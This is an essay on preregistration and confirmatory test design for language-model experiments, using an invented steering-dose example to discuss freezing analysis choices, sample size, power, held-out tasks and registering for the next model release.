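Höfler and colleagues propose a partial solution, writing possible departures into the plan. The team could have registered that it would switch to a particular, already fitted profile if the rough measure showed no clear difference. Eight would then be the right number of tests to correct for. A gain with a p-value of 0.034 would still not be significant, but one with a p-value of 0.004 would be, even on the same 60 tasks.

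## What a confirmatory test needs

A plan for the old 60 tasks can support only a very strong result. To find out whether dose 2 works on other tasks, the team needs new ones. It must settle every choice that could affect the result before drawing those tasks, and then run the test once.

### What to freeze

| Item | Entry in the invented example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The fitted direction and the code that turns replies into features | Refitting the measure until dose 2 comes out ahead |
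| Dose | Dose 2 only, with its steering vector and coefficient | Reporting whichever dose gained most |
| Scoring | Exact model version and settings, one reply per task in each arm | Generating or scoring replies again after a poor result |
| Exclusions | Rerun an empty reply once, then drop the task from both arms | Dropping the replies that spoil the result |
| Primary comparison | Average difference between dose 2 and baseline over all tasks | Switching to the legal tasks, or to another measure |
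| Pass rule | A gain with a two-sided p below 0.05 after a fixed number of tasks | Moving the threshold, or adding tasks until the test passes |

Freezing the profile doesn't correct errors in it, such as a preference for long replies. Fitting the profile on more development replies, or checking it against human ratings, should therefore happen before the freeze. The exclusion rule also needs a limit, because dropping empty replies makes a dose that produces many of them look better than it is.

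Several studies from 2026 show how to freeze a confirmatory test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a steering study, has a separate plan for each model. Each plan fixes the method for computing the steering direction, the layers, the predictions and a numeric pass threshold. The researchers locked each plan together with the held-out data files before any held-out result existed. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, the software checks the model's identifier after every call and stops if the identifier differs from the registered one. For *Don't Pick a Winner*, the researchers recorded a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

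A hash doesn't prove when someone made the file. Xu and Chen point out that only their own private repository records the freeze time of their third study. A public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted supplies an independent date, though not a check of the contents. The team behind *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) locked its plan and then registered an older draft by mistake, which OSF doesn't allow anyone to replace. (The draft had the same hypotheses and analysis model.)

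Plans can also contradict themselves. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), one clause of the plan barred the researchers from opening the test data until they had frozen every choice, while another let them reproduce a published result on that data before the freeze because the reproduction involved no fitting. They ran the reproduction first, and the paper reports the conflict and lists each later use of the test data.

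Most teams will have to depart from the plan somewhere. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) comes with a log of its departures, which include using 287 requests instead of 300, adding a dose and resampling the data in a simpler way. The researchers also ran a version of the resampling that was closer to the plan. All ten main contrasts stayed above zero, with intervals 0.93 to 1.02 times as wide, so the simpler method made little difference.

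### How many tasks

With a standard deviation of 15.5 points in each arm, the difference between dose 2 and baseline on a single task has a standard deviation $s$ of about 22 points. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. With one reply per task in each arm, it comes to

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest true effect the team wants to be able to detect. For a two-sided 5% test, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is $\delta$, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. A true effect of 6 points then needs about 105 tasks, and an effect of 3 points needs about 420, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

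Collecting more replies per task can reduce the number of tasks needed. If real differences between tasks make up a fifth of the variance, four replies per task in each arm reduce the number from 420 to about 170. If they make up three quarters, it falls only to about 340. Both options require more replies in total, so they make sense only when tasks are scarce.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) enlarged its sample by repeating tasks instead of adding new ones. Its pilot suggested a sample of 55 independent pairs of results per model. The study ran each of its 36 tasks 13 times, which makes 468 pairs. But results on the same task resemble each other, so the paper corrects for this by dividing the number of pairs by 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and outcome. The 468 pairs are therefore equivalent to between 38 and 195 independent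 ones, and the low end of that range is below the 55 suggested by the pilot.

### Planning on the screen's own estimate

A confirmatory test of 105 tasks has only 44% power if the true gain is 3.9 points, which is the 6-point gain in the screen minus the selection effect. That many tasks may seem enough if the test is planned around the uncorrected 6-point gain.

Repeating the screen on 60 new tasks would be worse. *Exact replication*, an article about animal studies, compares this to a coin toss, because a result that was only just significant has about a 50% chance of being significant again even if the original estimate is exactly right. In practice the chance is lower. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) uses data from more than 40,000 clinical trials to calculate that an exact replication has less than a 30% chance of being significant if the original p-value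 was 0.05, and about a 50% chance if it was 0.005. Steering screens may differ from clinical trials, but there is little reason to expect their results to replicate more often.

Researchers who plan replications have several rules for reducing the original estimate. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* mentions projects that cut it by 25% or 50%. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* describes a proposal by Simonsohn to plan for the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Applied to dose 2, these rules give very different tests:

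| Planned effect | Points | Tasks for 80% power | Power if the true gain is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen's estimate | 6 | 105 | 29% |
| Estimate less a quarter | 4.5 | 190 | 47% |
| Simonsohn's rule | 4.3 | 205 | 50% |
| Estimate less the selection effect | 3.9 | 250 | 58% |
| Estimate less half | 3 | 420 | 80% |

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* used a stricter rule, planning for 90% power to detect an effect two thirds the size of each original. Its samples were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals. For dose 2, this rule would require about 320 tasks.

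All these rules still depend on a noisy estimate. I think it's better to take only the standard deviation from the screen and set $\delta$ to the smallest gain worth having. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* did this. With a pilot standard deviation of 1.19 and a margin of 0.5, it needed about 90 answers per arm and collected 240. If the steering team has no use for a gain of less than 3 points, it needs 420 tasks, whatever gain the screen showed.

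### Stating a result that fails

With 420 tasks, the observed gain must reach about 2.1 points to be significant. If a team also requires it to reach 3 points, the smallest useful gain, a dose with a true gain of exactly 3 points would pass only half the time, so a rule like this needs a larger test.

Suppose dose 2 gains 0.5 points on the 420 tasks, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +2.6. The team can report that the test did not confirm a gain and that a gain of 3 points or more is unlikely. If dose 2 has no effect, a test of this size will rule out a 3-point gain about 80% of the time. With 105 tasks, the same result would have an interval from −3.7 to +4.7, and the team could say only that the test was inconclusive.

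To claim that an effect is negligible, a team should decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with its equivalence bounds. Calculating the test's power afterwards from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p-value. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* instead reports the smallest effects its design could detect.

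A prediction can also fail on one set of tasks and hold on another. The main prediction in *Don't Pick a Winner* was that a cautious way of answering questions would beat a plain one. The difference was −1.2 points on one set of questions (interval −5.0 to +2.4) and +6.8 on another (+4.2 to +9.4). The paper reports the first result as a failure and the second as a success.

### Sealed tasks and new tasks

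The easiest way to have unused data is to set some aside at the start. If the team had written 480 tasks and sealed 420 of them before its first look, the sealed tasks would have come from the same source as the tasks used in the screen.

Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) treated such a partition strictly in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*. They developed a rule for choosing which chemical compounds deserve further imaging, froze it, and applied it to 11,265 held-out compounds. The rule met six of seven criteria. The seventh required the upper bound on the share of the rule's choices that were unnecessary to be at most 35%. The estimate was 34.6%, but the upper bound was 38.0%, so they kept the laboratory's existing plan. Under their method, a revised rule needs a new held-out partition.

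A team that held back no tasks can collect new ones, as many as its sample-size calculation requires. The new tasks may differ from the old ones. For example, someone who has read the first replies may write prompts of the kind on which dose 2 did well. It helps to have written instructions for creating the tasks and a writer who hasn't seen any results. Randomly sampling prompts that users actually sent is better still, but this changes the population if one person invented the first 60 tasks.

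### A model released after registration

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a different source of unused data. Researchers who use language models to label data can try prompts and settings until the labels support the conclusion they want, and can then register the version that worked. Under the proposal, researchers develop the method on existing models, register it with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released, so nobody can have tuned the method on that model.

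Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be half the time. They tried 11 configurations, some with leading prompts, on 14 models released before the study's registration in March 2026 and six released after. A manipulation counted as successful if the model gave the wanted label to at least 3% of the reviews or at least 53% of the diary pairs.

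| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations, of all usable combinations of model and configuration | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

Of the seven configurations that worked on the last model before the registration, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first to qualify afterwards.

Much of this may be noise. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 diary pairs about 31% of the time, and would usually fall short on the next attempt. In the diary task, a manipulation that had worked on one model worked on the next in 27% of cases, hardly more than the 24% of all combinations that worked. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached that, while random guessing would produce about eight. So the diary results are weak evidence about whether a deliberate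 bias would carry over. In the peer reviews, which are better evidence, 26% of the manipulations worked again, compared with 12% of all combinations, so some bias apparently carried over, though most didn't.

The case for committing in advance doesn't depend on those percentages. Four of the six later models still gave a false result with at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and then searched across configurations could have found one. The protocol also seems to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built true differences into the diary data, the next model detected them again about as often as the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

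A team that doesn't want to wait for new models can hold back some existing ones. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) runs its held-out models last and never uses them for debugging. If the test software is repaired after a held-out model has run, the test has to start again with another model. Readers have to trust that nobody queried the held-out models earlier.

### New models and new tasks answer different questions

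The steering team needs new tasks rather than a new model, because running the old 60 tasks on a new model would keep the lucky draw of tasks. Suppose dose 2 has no average effect, task differences make up three quarters of the variance in the screen, and half of that part is common to both models. After a 6-point gain in the screen, the expected gain would be about 2.3 points on the new model with the old tasks, and zero on the old model with new tasks.

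The opposite mistake is also possible. Dose 2 could work well on all kinds of tasks in the first model and do nothing in the second. Results from the second model would then seem to refute a claim that was true of the first.

A steering vector computed from one model's activations also has no fixed meaning in another's, and the same coefficient may have a much stronger or weaker effect there. The team could therefore register only its procedure for finding the vector and calibrating its strength. Next-model registration is better suited to prompts, which researchers can reuse word for word.

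### A second stage with new doses

A team can also test an effect at doses it hasn't tried. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) did this with simulated groups of ten AI agents in a scenario of growing coercion. The dose was the share of agents with an added safety instruction. One outcome was an index of "dissociation", which rises when agents produce more protective speech and inner monologue and less sexual content.

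The first stage compared doses of 0% and 100% in 16 languages, with 480 planned runs. Fukui then registered four hypotheses and, 17 minutes later, started a second stage with doses of 30%, 50% and 70% and 720 planned runs. That gap is long enough because the hypotheses only had to be registered before the second stage started.

The second stage reused the model, scenario, languages and scale from the first, which alone would limit how far the result extends. The main test, of whether dissociation rises with the dose, also pooled the runs from both stages. Doses furthest from the average contribute most to the estimate of a slope. With equal numbers of runs per dose, the squared distances from the average dose add up to 0.50 for the two old doses and 0.08 for the three new ones, so about 86% of the information about the slope came from data that Fukui had analysed before registering.

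The new data helped to test the other hypotheses to varying degrees. To test one of them, Fukui divided the languages by the direction of their first-stage effect and then checked whether the groups differed. This is circular to the extent that the test includes first-stage runs. Another hypothesis was that dissociation would rise more steeply in languages from countries that are more accepting of authority. The first stage had shown a correlation of 0.56, and Fukui set the pass bar at 0.3, which 16 pairs of unrelated numbers would exceed about 13% of the time. The result was 0.47 with a p-value of 0.064, and Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported. The new doses were most useful for testing a third hypothesis, that the effect would change abruptly around the middle, and they showed no such change.

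The steering team could apply the same idea with less reuse by registering one new dose on each side of dose 2 and running both on fresh tasks with a new baseline. A real peak at dose 2 should also raise scores at nearby doses, which there would be no reason to expect if the peak were due to chance. These would be additional comparisons, so the test of dose 2 should remain the primary one.

### What registration can't rule out

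*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for preregistration plans. Researchers state the exact model version and settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for handling refusals and malformed replies, the primary outcome and the decision rule. To show that a result is robust, they list all the models and prompts in advance and report the results for every one. The template allows a staged design if the plan already includes the rules for the next stage, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

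To show why this is needed, Vaccaro tested whether an initial number shifts a model's later estimates towards it, as it does in people. The study ran 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for handling outliers. Depending on the version, the effect was stronger than in people, absent or reversed.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without anyone noticing.

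The main weakness of registration is that it can show that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that nobody had already run it. Researchers can't get results from a drug trial before they have patients, but they can run a released model on the same prompts before registering. In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore report how many prompts and models they tried and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. Vaccaro admits that they can lie about both.

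The protection is stronger if some part of the data doesn't exist yet. That part is the model in the protocol by Thomas and colleagues, and it should be the tasks for dose 2. The team could register a rule for drawing 420 prompts at random from those that users send in the following month. It could still run dose 2 privately on as many older prompts as it liked, but it couldn't find out in advance whether the new draw would favour dose 2 by chance.
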